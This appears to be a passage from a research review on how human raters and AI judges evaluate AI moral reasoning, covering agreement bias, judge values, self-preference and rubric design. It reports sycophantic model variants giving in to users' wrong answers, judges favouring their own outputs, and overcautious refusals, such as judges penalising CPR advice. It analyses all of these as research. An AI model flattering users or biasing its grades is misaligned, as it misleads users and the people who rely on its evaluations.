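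Ratings of this kind can make a more reliable model look worse. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the baseline no special instructions. After a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version finished with 82% correct, the baseline with 60% and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%.

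Naveed and Fain then had each of 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version lower than the baseline, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already very agreeable. In tests where a user stated an opinion, the baseline's answers supported that opinion 72 to 80% of the time.

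The study recorded participants' opinions before each conversation, but its instructions changed the model's tone as well as its tendency to agree, so participants may have disliked being contradicted or only the way the model did it. They also never had to choose between a true answer and a pleasant one, because the accuracy figures came from a separate test. Naveed and Fain could find the gap only because factual questions have known correct answers. If people also prefer a model that gives in to them on moral questions, their ratings alone won't reveal it.

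### Studies cited as evidence of good moral reasoning

In the experiments above, researchers varied whether the AI agreed with the person rating it. The studies that people usually cite to show that AI reasons well about ethics compare AI answers with human ones, but do not control which answer the rater agrees with.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, a university student had written one passage and GPT-4 had written the other. The researchers didn't mention AI at this stage, and only seven participants guessed that a machine had written some of the passages. For each pair, participants answered ten questions, such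 as which author was more virtuous or more intelligent, and could choose either passage or neither. They preferred GPT-4's passages overall, and the effect was large.

Aharoni and colleagues do not report asking participants for their own verdicts on the acts first. They asked which passage participants agreed with more, but counted the answer as one of the ten components of quality. They also chose the student passages partly by how much two trained raters agreed with them. The quality score therefore included agreement, although its direct contribution was small. Each component is the number of pairs in which a participant preferred GPT-4's passage minus the number in which they preferred the student's, so it runs from −10 to 10. GPT-4's average lead is about 1.3, or about 1.2 without the agreement question. Agreement might also have influenced the other nine answers, but that is harder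 to check.

The ratings give some reason to think that agreement with a passage's verdict didn't influence raters much. If agreement had produced GPT-4's lead, the lead should have been smallest for acts that almost everybody condemns, such as robbing a man at gunpoint. Both passages about the robbery said it was wrong, so raters had no reason to prefer either one for its verdict. But the lead was larger for such acts than for breaches of etiquette, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant, where the two passages were more likely to disagree.

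Some raters may have preferred GPT-4's passages for their style rather than their reasoning. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal as the original experiment, attributes the result to style. Several details of the experiment fit this explanation. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' passages. GPT-4's lead was greatest for traits that polished prose tends to suggest, at 2.96 for intelligence and 2.40 for rationality. Its lead was only 1.17 for virtue, and it had no lead for compassion. When the researchers later asked how the passages differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length, though by then they knew that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair.

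Aharoni and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They capped the length of GPT-4's answers and removed phrases such as "In my opinion". They also pointed out that style and content are hard to separate because readers use word choice to work out what a passage means. On the robbery, GPT-4 wrote about the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy", while the student wrote about "a hard-working person" losing money to somebody's addiction. The first passage sounds more educated, but it also includes a principle missing from the second. Style may even appeal to a rater's values, since somebody who thinks of ethics in terms of rights could prefer the first passage for that reason.

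In work published in 2025, Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray first compared moral explanations from a GPT model with those of ordinary people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that raters found the AI's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its assessments more often. In the second study, 900 online raters judged advice on 50 dilemmas, written by GPT-4o and by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* Ethicist column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but no more nuanced.

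Neither The Decoder nor Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* mentions any record of what the raters themselves thought about the dilemmas. Without that record, a small lead for the AI is hard to interpret. Suppose two answers are equally good but reach opposite verdicts, and 60% of raters share the AI's verdict. If agreeing with an answer raises a rater's score for it by half a standard deviation, about the average effect in the political experiments, the AI will lead by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 standard deviations, only because its verdict is more popular.

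The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a related objection in Scientific American. He argued that crowd-workers who read quickly might struggle to accept a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought, and he saw no reason to trust their average judgment over Appiah's. Such readers would most underrate careful arguments for unwelcome verdicts, because they take in the verdict more easily than the argument.

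Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed both style and expertise by having GPT-4 imitate a sample of Appiah's writing and by recruiting 17 academics and clergy with experience of ethical questions, 69 MBA students and 100 online participants. None of the raters knew which answers came from AI. Some rated the usefulness of single answers on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4's average was indistinguishable from Appiah's. Others chose between an answer from each, and picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The figure was 60% for the online participants, 56% for the experts and 51% for the MBA students, and only the online participants' figure was clearly above half.

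GPT-4's advantage was therefore much smaller than in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues. Matching the style or replacing students with a professional philosopher could have reduced it. Pairwise grading may encourage people to take sides, which would explain the difference between the two formats, but a direct choice may also be better at detecting small differences. Meincke and colleagues report no verdicts from their raters, and these can't be inferred from the raters' expertise. The panel included pastors, a rabbi and university ethicists, who could easily disagree about a dilemma involving infidelity.

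*Discerning What Matters* asked raters narrower questions. The researchers recruited 590 online participants for one experiment and 586 for another. Each participant compared pairs of answers and decided which was better at each of the study's five parts of moral reasoning. The researchers then estimated a score *β* for each source of answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers source A to source B is

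*P*(A preferred to B) = e^*β*_A / (e^*β*_A + e^*β*_B).

The researchers set the score of ordinary people's answers to 0. In the first experiment, which used published cases, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so raters should prefer its answer to an ordinary person's about 58% of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, scored −0.35 on the same measure, so raters should prefer its answer about 41% of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people.

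Narrow questions partly protect against the agreement effect. A rater who thinks the doctor should tell can still see that an opposing answer listed more of the relevant facts. But a rater could also award all five points to the answer whose conclusion they like. The researchers recorded age, gender, country, education and religion, but report nothing about the raters' views on the cases.

In the first experiment, 69% of raters lived in the United States or Canada, while in the second, 73% lived in the United Kingdom. The harder cases are the more likely reason the models did worse, but differences between the two groups' moral views could have contributed.

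Agreement among raters doesn't show whether they were judging the reasoning or following their own values. On average, just under three-quarters of the raters in a comparison chose the more popular answer. That is better than chance, but with eight to twelve raters per comparison, random choices would put an average of 61 to 64% of votes on the more popular answer. Raters who share a moral outlook would also tend to choose the same answers even if they ignored the reasoning.

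### How little the reasons add

Removing an AI's reasoning is another way to test whether people respond to it, and Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) did this in the last of three studies in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They gave 663 people in the UK an everyday dilemma, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. Participants marked their verdict on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). They then asked a chatbot their own questions, returned to the dilemma and read advice recommending the selfish option.

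One group read advice that gave sensible reasons. A second group read advice of similar length that only made the recommendation and restated the situation. A third group read advice with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. Participants then gave their verdicts again.

The first two groups together moved an average of 8.4 points towards the advice, with no reliable difference between them. The group that got no reasons moved 6.9 points. Sensible reasons may have added something, but too little to distinguish from chance. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points away from the advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation if nothing in it looks obviously wrong. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in which adding a short justification to ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death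 dilemma did not make it more persuasive.

An AI's ability to change people's moral opinions is therefore poor evidence that it reasons well. When Landes and colleagues asked whether the chatbot had supported its recommendation with good reasons, participants rated the sensible advice highest and the absurd advice lowest. They could still recognise better reasons, even though the reasons hardly affected their verdicts. However, absurd reasons are easy to spot, and the study did not test whether people could rank two competent arguments.

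The experiment also shows why researchers should record raters' own verdicts before showing them the AI's answer. Some people adopt the AI's verdict whether or not it comes with reasons. If researchers ask for their views only afterwards, these people will seem to have agreed with the AI all along.

In their first study, Landes and colleagues found a much larger difference in ratings. They gave 189 people advice on six everyday dilemmas, and each person received either only altruistic advice or only selfish advice. GPT-4o wrote both sets to the same length. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the quality of the altruistic advice 78.9 on average and the selfish advice 39.2. Whether they thought the adviser was ChatGPT or a philosopher made no difference to these ratings.

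That gap is about 1.6 standard deviations, three times the average effect in the political experiments. Part of it could well be an agreement effect. Participants in the third study leaned towards the altruistic option by 25 points before they saw any advice, so people in the first study probably leaned that way too. But the selfish advice may also have been worse. The laptop seller was told that the uncle would "likely understand", which is a weak defence of breaking a promise. The first study recorded participants' verdicts only after they had seen the advice, so its results can't separate these explanations.

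The second and third studies come closest to a proper test because participants gave their verdicts first and rated the chatbot later. Landes and colleagues were studying persuasion, and they report no analysis of whether people who already agreed with the advice rated it more highly. They have published their data, so others could check. For example, they could compare how participants in the third study who initially favoured the selfish option and those who opposed it rated the same reasons. Most participants leaned the same way, and they rated the reasons only after reconsidering their verdicts, which would complicate the comparison. But it would estimate the agreement effect on AI moral reasoning directly rather than by analogy with political arguments.

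The other experiments on moral answers can't supply that estimate. Cheng and colleagues asked for verdicts too late, while Aharoni and colleagues, Meincke and colleagues, and *Discerning What Matters* report no verdicts from their raters. Rathje and colleagues, and Naveed and Fain, did ask for opinions first, but their studies were about politics and policy and measured how people felt about a chatbot rather than how well it reasoned.

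### Annotators' values and their labels

Researchers studying data labelling started recording the values of *annotators*, the people who label text, some years earlier. Annotators' labels often become training data for AI. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked annotators about their politics and racial attitudes and had them judge whether online posts were toxic. More conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. In 2024, Aida Davani and colleagues extended this work to 4,309 people in 21 countries and found that individual moral values helped explain what people considered offensive.

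These studies are older, did not involve AI moral reasoning, and concern a different kind of judgment from grading reasoning. Calling a post offensive is itself a moral verdict, so we would expect an annotator's values to affect it, and two annotators who disagree may both be doing the job properly.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues studied ratings of AI answers more directly in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and preferences, then had them talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. People's preferences varied enough that the results depended on whom the researchers asked. A developer comparing two models on moral questions could therefore get a different winner by recruiting different raters.

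## How model judges bring in values of their own

A model judge can favor one side of a dilemma, as a person can, even though it has nothing to gain from either verdict. People wrote most of the text it learned from, and its developer trained it to behave in particular ways. If researchers asked it many times whether the doctor should tell the man with terminal cancer, it would probably give one verdict more often than the other, and that tendency acts as its prior.

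### How values reach a judge and its scores

A language model first learns to predict text, and in doing so picks up which moral views are common and how people argue for them. Developers then reward it for answers that raters or another model prefer, so it can absorb the values behind those preferences. Some developers also write down how their models should behave, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In methods like Constitutional AI, such a document guides the feedback a model gets in training.

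Training can give a model judge values directly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company rewards Claude for answers that come closer to a list of written character traits, such as avoiding strong partisan stances where reasonable people can disagree. That trait reflects a value, a preference for balance over conviction. A judge trained this way may give higher marks to a moral answer that presents both sides than to one that argues firmly and well for one side.

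A model judge's values can affect its scores even when it follows its instructions. Suppose a rubric awards points for weighing the relevant considerations well. A judge that puts honesty first will award those points to a "tell him" answer but not to a "respect the family" answer. Its written explanation would mention only the weighing, so a reader could easily mistake it for a neutral criticism of the reasoning.

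*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) measured some of these priorities by giving 21 models from six developers a survey of 116 short scenes in which somebody does something questionable. The survey follows moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In a fairness scene, for example, a student copies a classmate's answers, and in a loyalty scene an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The models rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

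On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings, and a developer's more capable models were usually further from the human average.

Kirgis could not tell which stage of training produced the differences, but suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The terminal diagnosis case contains this conflict, since the family is asking the doctor to put their wishes ahead of openness with the patient. A judge with these priorities might start out closer to "tell him", but this is conjecture, because Kirgis asked the models how wrong acts were, not how good arguments were. The average American's ratings aren't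 a correct answer, so the gaps show that the models differ from people, not that they are mistaken.

Models from different developers also favour different values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave twelve models requests that forced a choice between two values, such as doing what a user asked and giving sound business advice. Ethical responsibility was prioritised most consistently by Claude models, emotional depth by Gemini models, and efficiency by OpenAI's models and Grok. However, the researchers used Claude 4 Opus to identify the values in each answer, so its own values may have affected the results.

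### The bootstrapping argument

Some researchers doubt that a model can grade moral reasoning before it has been shown to reason well about morality. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, make this argument about moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. They compare using model judges without an answer key to "having the students mark each other's homework", because a judge has to recognise those features itself to grade another model's sensitivity. Researchers therefore need to know that the judge is morally sensitive, but whether models are morally sensitive is what they set out to test.

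Snoswell and colleagues point out that recognising a good answer is generally easier than producing one. A judge that would not have raised the question of whether the patient wants to know may therefore still give credit to an answer that does. But if an answer never mentions the patient's wishes, nothing prompts such a judge to consider them, and it may give the answer full marks.

Another reply is to find independent evidence that the judge has the ability. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that models have substantial moral knowledge, and that with better elicitation even some smaller ones do well on four abilities involved in moral reasoning. Such results make model judges more credible if the evidence doesn't depend on a model judge's grades. Human grades can avoid this circularity, but they bring human values back in. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons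 with people for simple cases. For harder ones, they avoid judges by checking whether a model names the same features after irrelevant details are added.

The bootstrapping argument concerns ability, so answering it would not solve the problem of values. Two able judges might both notice that the man has a right to know and that the news could devastate him, yet weigh these considerations differently. Evidence that a model reasons competently about morality therefore doesn't show that it will grade both sides of a dispute impartially.

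### The No-Consensus experiment

The most detailed test of whether judges take sides is a Meta study, *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025). It examines whether models that sound neutral when they answer a divisive question stay neutral when they judge other people's answers to it.

The researchers assembled about 900 questions from ten datasets, each with two defensible answers. Two datasets contained moral dilemmas. One had 43 written scenarios, such as whether doctors should take bone marrow from one patient, paralysing that patient, to save four others from paralysis. The other had 100 disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues also used. For the datasets that recorded people's votes, the researchers mostly kept questions on which no answer had won more than 70%.

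Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, took three roles:

- **Answering.** The model read the question and could agree, disagree or call it debatable. Neutrality was the percentage of questions it called debatable.
- **Judging.** A second copy of the model wrote a text of up to 100 words for each side, and the model graded them. In pairwise grading, neutrality was the percentage of ties. In pointwise grading, from 0 to 10, it was the percentage of pairs with identical scores. The researchers averaged both over three runs.
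- **Debating.** Two copies argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy named a winner or declared a tie. Neutrality was the percentage of ties, averaged over both orders of presentation.

On the 43 written dilemmas, the percentages of neutral outcomes were as follows:

| | Answering | Pairwise judging | Pointwise judging | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84 | 39 | 34 | 30 |
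| Mistral 7B | 79 | 14 | 21 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 3 | 32 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47 | 1 | 29 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40 | 3 | 60 | 1 |

Every model was less neutral in pairwise judging than in answering, including on the Reddit disputes. Debate didn't restore neutrality, except that Llama 3.1 8B declared ties in more of the Reddit disputes than it had called debatable. In pointwise judging, Claude 3.5 Haiku became more neutral on both moral datasets and Llama 3.1 70B on one, while the other models became less neutral.

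Radharapu and colleagues also compared the judges with the people who had voted on the questions. They gave each side 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, then averaged these scores across rounds. Pairwise judges picked winners more decisively than pointwise judges, so their scores were further from the split in the human vote.

The drop in neutrality is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three roles measure different things. A person can consider a question debatable and still think one of two short texts about it is better. Pointwise scores can also tie because a judge rates nearly everything highly, as these judges did. Neutrality in the answering role also depended partly on the prompt. In an early trial without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side.

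Some evidence suggests that verdicts had little effect on the judges' assessments. GPT-4o gave very low scores to all bare answers, such as "Yes" and "No", so it wasn't rewarding a verdict on its own. The transcripts suggested to the researchers that judges gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the side taken, and often declared a tie when both texts argued well. Winning and losing scores differed by an average of only 1.13 points out of 10.

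There are also signs that the judges' own values affected their verdicts. Judges often resolved moral dilemmas by favouring whichever option saved more lives, which is a substantive moral position. Radharapu and colleagues give examples of this but do not count how often it happened. They also found that each judge called ties at nearly the same rate when they swapped in different debaters, and they infer that a judge's stance is inherent. But a stable rate of ties shows only that some judges call ties more readily than others. To show a stable stance, a judge would have to favour the same side of a question whoever argued for it.

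### Whether a judge's own verdict predicts its score

More recent judges can at least report a verdict accurately. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a Claude Opus judge and a GPT judge each recorded which side free-text moral answers took. They disagreed on 159 of 22,741 answers, and in each of those cases one judge had found that the answer did not clearly take a side. Neither judge reversed a verdict when the researchers changed the order or wording of the labels.

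*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar with a judge that had a known leaning. GPT-4o-mini was the most pro-American model in the study, but when it labelled other models' stances on 150 deliberately hard items, it disagreed with a human about the direction in only 4.7% of cases. However, grading an argument leaves far more room for the judge's values than labelling a stance does, because it requires evaluation rather than just reading.

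*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied a task closer to grading. It recorded debating models' prior beliefs and had a model judge compare their arguments. The judge tended to rate arguments that contradicted the debaters' beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Because the beliefs were the debaters', this result can't show how the judge's own prior beliefs affected its ratings. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, it tended to rate arguments it disagreed with more highly on these qualities, the reverse of an agreement effect.

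To test directly for an agreement effect, researchers could ask a judge for its verdict on each dilemma many times, then have it grade equally good arguments for both sides in separate conversations. If the judge gave higher marks to the side it usually took, and judges with opposite verdicts showed opposite preferences, that would be strong evidence of the effect. None of these studies did this. Radharapu and colleagues had much of the necessary data, since the same models answered and judged the same questions, but the rates they report show how often a model took a side, not whether it took the same side in both roles.

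Such a test would need arguments whose quality had been checked independently. In the No-Consensus experiment, the same model wrote and judged the texts. If it wrote better arguments for the side it favoured, its preference for that side could reflect a real difference in quality. The small gap in scores doesn't rule this out, because the same model gave the scores.

### Judges applying a written specification

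Model judges can reach different verdicts even when they are given the same detailed rules, which might leave less room for their own values. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked each to judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied. Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%.

The judges' overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. This statistic extends kappa to more than two graders:

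κ = (*P*_o − *P*_e) / (1 − *P*_e),

where *P*_o is the average agreement between pairs of judges and *P*_e is the agreement expected by chance. The pairs agreed on 67.5%, 72.4% and 76.8% of responses, an average of 72.2%. Since the judges flagged 40% of responses on average, two judges flagging at random would agree on 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. Kappa is therefore about (0.722 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42. The judges got less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

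Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. If Claude and o3 had interpreted the rules the same way and differed only in strictness, Claude would have flagged everything o3 flagged and some milder cases as well. They would have disagreed on 48.1 − 35.5 = 12.6% of responses, but they disagreed on 32.5%. So o3 must have flagged about 10% of all responses while Claude passed them, even though Claude was stricter overall. Gemini and o3 were almost equally strict and still disagreed on 23%. Some of the disagreement could be noise, since a judge may not give the same response the same label twice.

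Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the rules, and their examples show how values could be involved. In one, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote it. o3 passed the response because it contained no false statements, while Claude flagged it because leaving out well-established science made it less accurate. In another, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in Gen-Z slang, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal as polite pushback in the user's interest, while Claude objected that users are allowed to have their own material transformed.

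The rules didn't settle either case, so the judge had to decide how much weight to give accuracy, respect or the user's wishes. Unclear rules and differing values can therefore both contribute to a disagreement, since a judge's priorities matter most where the rule is unclear. But Claude sided against the user's wishes in the first case and with them in the second, so the examples don't show a simple preference for or against autonomy. To attribute the disagreement to values, researchers would have to show that a judge favors the same values across many rules.

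Judges can also make the opposite mistake of following a rule's wording when it conflicts with ordinary moral sense. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers' models follow the developers' own rules, as scored by the developers' own judges. Anthropic's models did so about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. One of OpenAI's rules required models to prevent imminent harm but to offer only disclaimers and generic advice. Judges marked responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life, so the low score reflected the values of whoever worded the rule.

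The choice of judge may matter less for ranking whole models than for grading single responses. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted rules from eleven documents, including the Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and financial regulations. They tested models on the rules and computed a compliance score,

1 − Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is the average violation of rule *i*, from 0 to 1, and the weight *w*ᵢ is 5 for a "must" rule and 1.5 for a "should" rule. A model that kept one "must" rule and broke one "should" rule would score 1 − 1.5/6.5, or 0.77.

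Rhodes and Singer first used a Claude judge, then had judges from Google and OpenAI regrade some of the same responses. On average, the Google judge scored models 0.037 higher than Claude had, and the OpenAI judge scored them 0.098 lower. One model's score varied by 0.216 depending on the judge. But the ranking hardly changed. The Google and OpenAI judges ranked the models identically, and their ranking differed from Claude's only in the order of two models that were 0.02 apart.

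This pattern looks more like strictness than the one Zhang and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. Disagreements about particular rules can cancel out over hundreds of rules, leaving mainly a difference in overall severity. Averaging over many dilemmas might likewise rank models reliably, even if the grade for any one dilemma depended on the judge. But the judges' leanings cancel out only if they are unrelated to the differences between the models. If a judge favours "tell him" and one model recommends telling far more often than another, adding more dilemmas of the same kind won't remove that model's advantage.

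### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a model judge's tendency to favour answers written by itself or its model family. It is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may be the better one. Researchers therefore count how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is known to be worse.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, noticed that this method has a flaw too. A judge that got a maths problem wrong probably can't tell which answer to it is right. It will then often vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To correct for this, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The self-preference on a question *x* is then the difference between two probabilities:

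Δ*s*(*x*) = *P*(judge prefers its own worse answer to the better one) − *P*(judge prefers another model's worse answer to the better one).

For example, on multiple-choice knowledge questions that it had got wrong, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answer an average of 35.5% of the vote. The correction reduced its self-preference to 0.3 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answer 62% of the vote, and its self-preference was still 19 points after the correction. Over 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the results remained statistically significant after the correction.

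None of the tasks involved moral reasoning. The correction removed nearly all the self-preference in a set of maths problems but only about two thirds in a test of truthfulness, which might suggest that more remains where answers are harder to check. The pattern was inconsistent, though, as several judges kept a strong self-preference on the multiple-choice questions. On open-ended tasks, the researchers also had to rely on other models to decide which answer was worse, which would raise the bootstrapping problem again for moral answers.

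More capable judges don't necessarily favor their own answers less. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. This study, too, relied on model judges to decide which answers were equally good. Greater capability was often unrelated to lower self-preference, and sometimes went with more of it. Having judges compare answers on one dimension at a time reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

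Rhodes and Singer found little favouritism by their Claude judge towards Claude models. If the judge had inflated those models' scores, the scores should have fallen relative to other models' when judges from Google and OpenAI replaced it. The two Claude models' relative scores changed by between −0.017 and +0.045, and three of the four changes were increases.

On moral questions, apparent self-preference could be a preference for answers the judge agrees with. Models from the same family have similar training, so they are likely to reach the same verdicts and give weight to the same considerations. A judge might therefore favour an answer from its own family even if it has no tendency to favour its own writing. The correction by Roytburg and colleagues wouldn't separate these two explanations unless the substitute answer reached the same verdict. Hiding the author's name wouldn't separate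 them either, although names can themselves shift a judge's scores.

### When judges agree with one another

Researchers often respond to concerns about a judge's bias by showing that a judge from another developer gives similar scores, as Anthropic did in its test of political even-handedness. The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair covering the same topic from opposing political perspectives. One request might ask for an argument for Democratic healthcare policy, for example, and the other for an argument for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

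Anthropic checked a subsample of the grades against those of other judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another on only 85%. Claude had also rated two competitors' models slightly above Anthropic's own, which is evidence against crude favouritism.

These percentages include agreement by chance, which can be high when most responses pass. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). Judges from different developers also agreed less closely on the models' overall scores. For even-handedness, the correlation between the two Claude judges' scores was above 0.99, compared with 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

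GPT-5 and Claude differed most in grading Llama 4, and Anthropic looked into the gap by hand. GPT-5 sometimes gave a passing grade to pairs in which one response was polite but never did what the user had asked, or in which one side got a noticeably more persuasive answer. Claude gave such pairs a failing grade. The two judges applied the same instructions with somewhat different standards of fairness, so their disagreement was as much about values as about facts.

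Model judges that agree may be right, or they may share a bias. Kirgis found that models from most developers put more weight on care and fairness than humans do on average, and less on loyalty. Judges with those priorities could agree closely about an argument that appeals to family loyalty while all underrating it. Human graders may agree less partly because they make more careless errors and partly because their values differ more. Anthropic does not report its human graders' politics, so we can't separate these explanations using the 85% figure.

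*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives direct evidence of a bias shared by model judges. Their ratings of how a model behaved tended to match that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm did not explain the match. Using several judges, checking that they agree and reversing the order of answers are ways to reduce differences between judges, so none would remove a bias they share.

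Adding more judges with the same leaning wouldn't correct the average, just as adding more human raters who share a prior wouldn't. If judges from three developers each added half a point to "tell him" answers, their scores could agree closely and still average half a point too high.

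## How grading rubrics carry their authors' values

A rubric can limit how much a model judge's own leanings affect a grade because it replaces one overall judgment with many narrow questions, most of which don't mention a verdict. But people who disagree about the terminal diagnosis case would probably write rubrics with different questions and weights.

### How MoReBench works

One of the most ambitious tests of this kind comes from Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*. They assembled 1,000 moral dilemmas, each a choice between two actions. In about 59% of them a person needs advice, and in the rest the AI has to act for itself. A group of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, which contain 23,018 criteria, or about 23 per dilemma. Each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions:

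- **Identifying** (39% of criteria): noticing the relevant considerations and assumptions.
- **Logical process** (24%): explaining how the considerations weigh against one another.
- **Helpful outcome** (16%): making the available options and their consequences clear.
- **Clear process** (13%): reasoning in a systematic and well-supported way.
- **Harmless outcome** (8%): avoiding illegal or harmful advice.

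The rubric's author gives each criterion a weight, from +3 for something essential to a good answer to −3 for a disastrous mistake. A second expert then adds, rewrites or removes criteria, under instructions to remove any that assume a moral claim many philosophers reject. The research team checks the result.

Finally, a model judge, GPT-oss-120b, reads the answer and decides yes or no on each criterion. As the paper describes the scoring, an answer gets credit for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones:

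score = 100 × Σ |*w*ᵢ|*c*ᵢ / Σ |*w*ᵢ|,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the answer earns the credit and 0 if it doesn't.

Yes-or-no decisions still leave the judge some discretion. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two model judges on 2,793 such decisions in a test unrelated to ethics. The judges agreed on 78.5%, and the same judge was more lenient in three quarters of the disagreements.

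### Choosing the criteria

An author's values can affect a rubric through what it leaves out. Chiu and colleagues published their full rubric for a dilemma about a Himalayan expedition. The leader must decide whether to continue to the summit, where a physiologist called Maya hopes to gather data that could help treat oxygen deprivation. But Alex, the team's most reliable climber, is showing early signs of altitude sickness. The 20 criteria include points for mentioning the lost research, the grant money, the researchers' reputations and Maya's wish to go on. There are no points for considering what Alex wants. The author may have thought that a confused climber can't decide whether to go on, or may not have considered Alex's wishes at all.

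The same rubric takes off points for claiming that one option is universally correct, which favours a cautious, balanced style of ethics. Someone who believes that a leader must never risk a life for research would lose points for saying so outright, even with a good argument.

More of the criteria reward identifying considerations than weighing them, so an answer can score well by mentioning many considerations. Longer answers have more room to do this, so Chiu and colleagues also calculated a score that corrects for length. In the Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families, the smallest model did best before the correction and the largest did best after it. Both scores are reasonable, but they reflect different views about whether a good moral reasoner should be thorough or concise.

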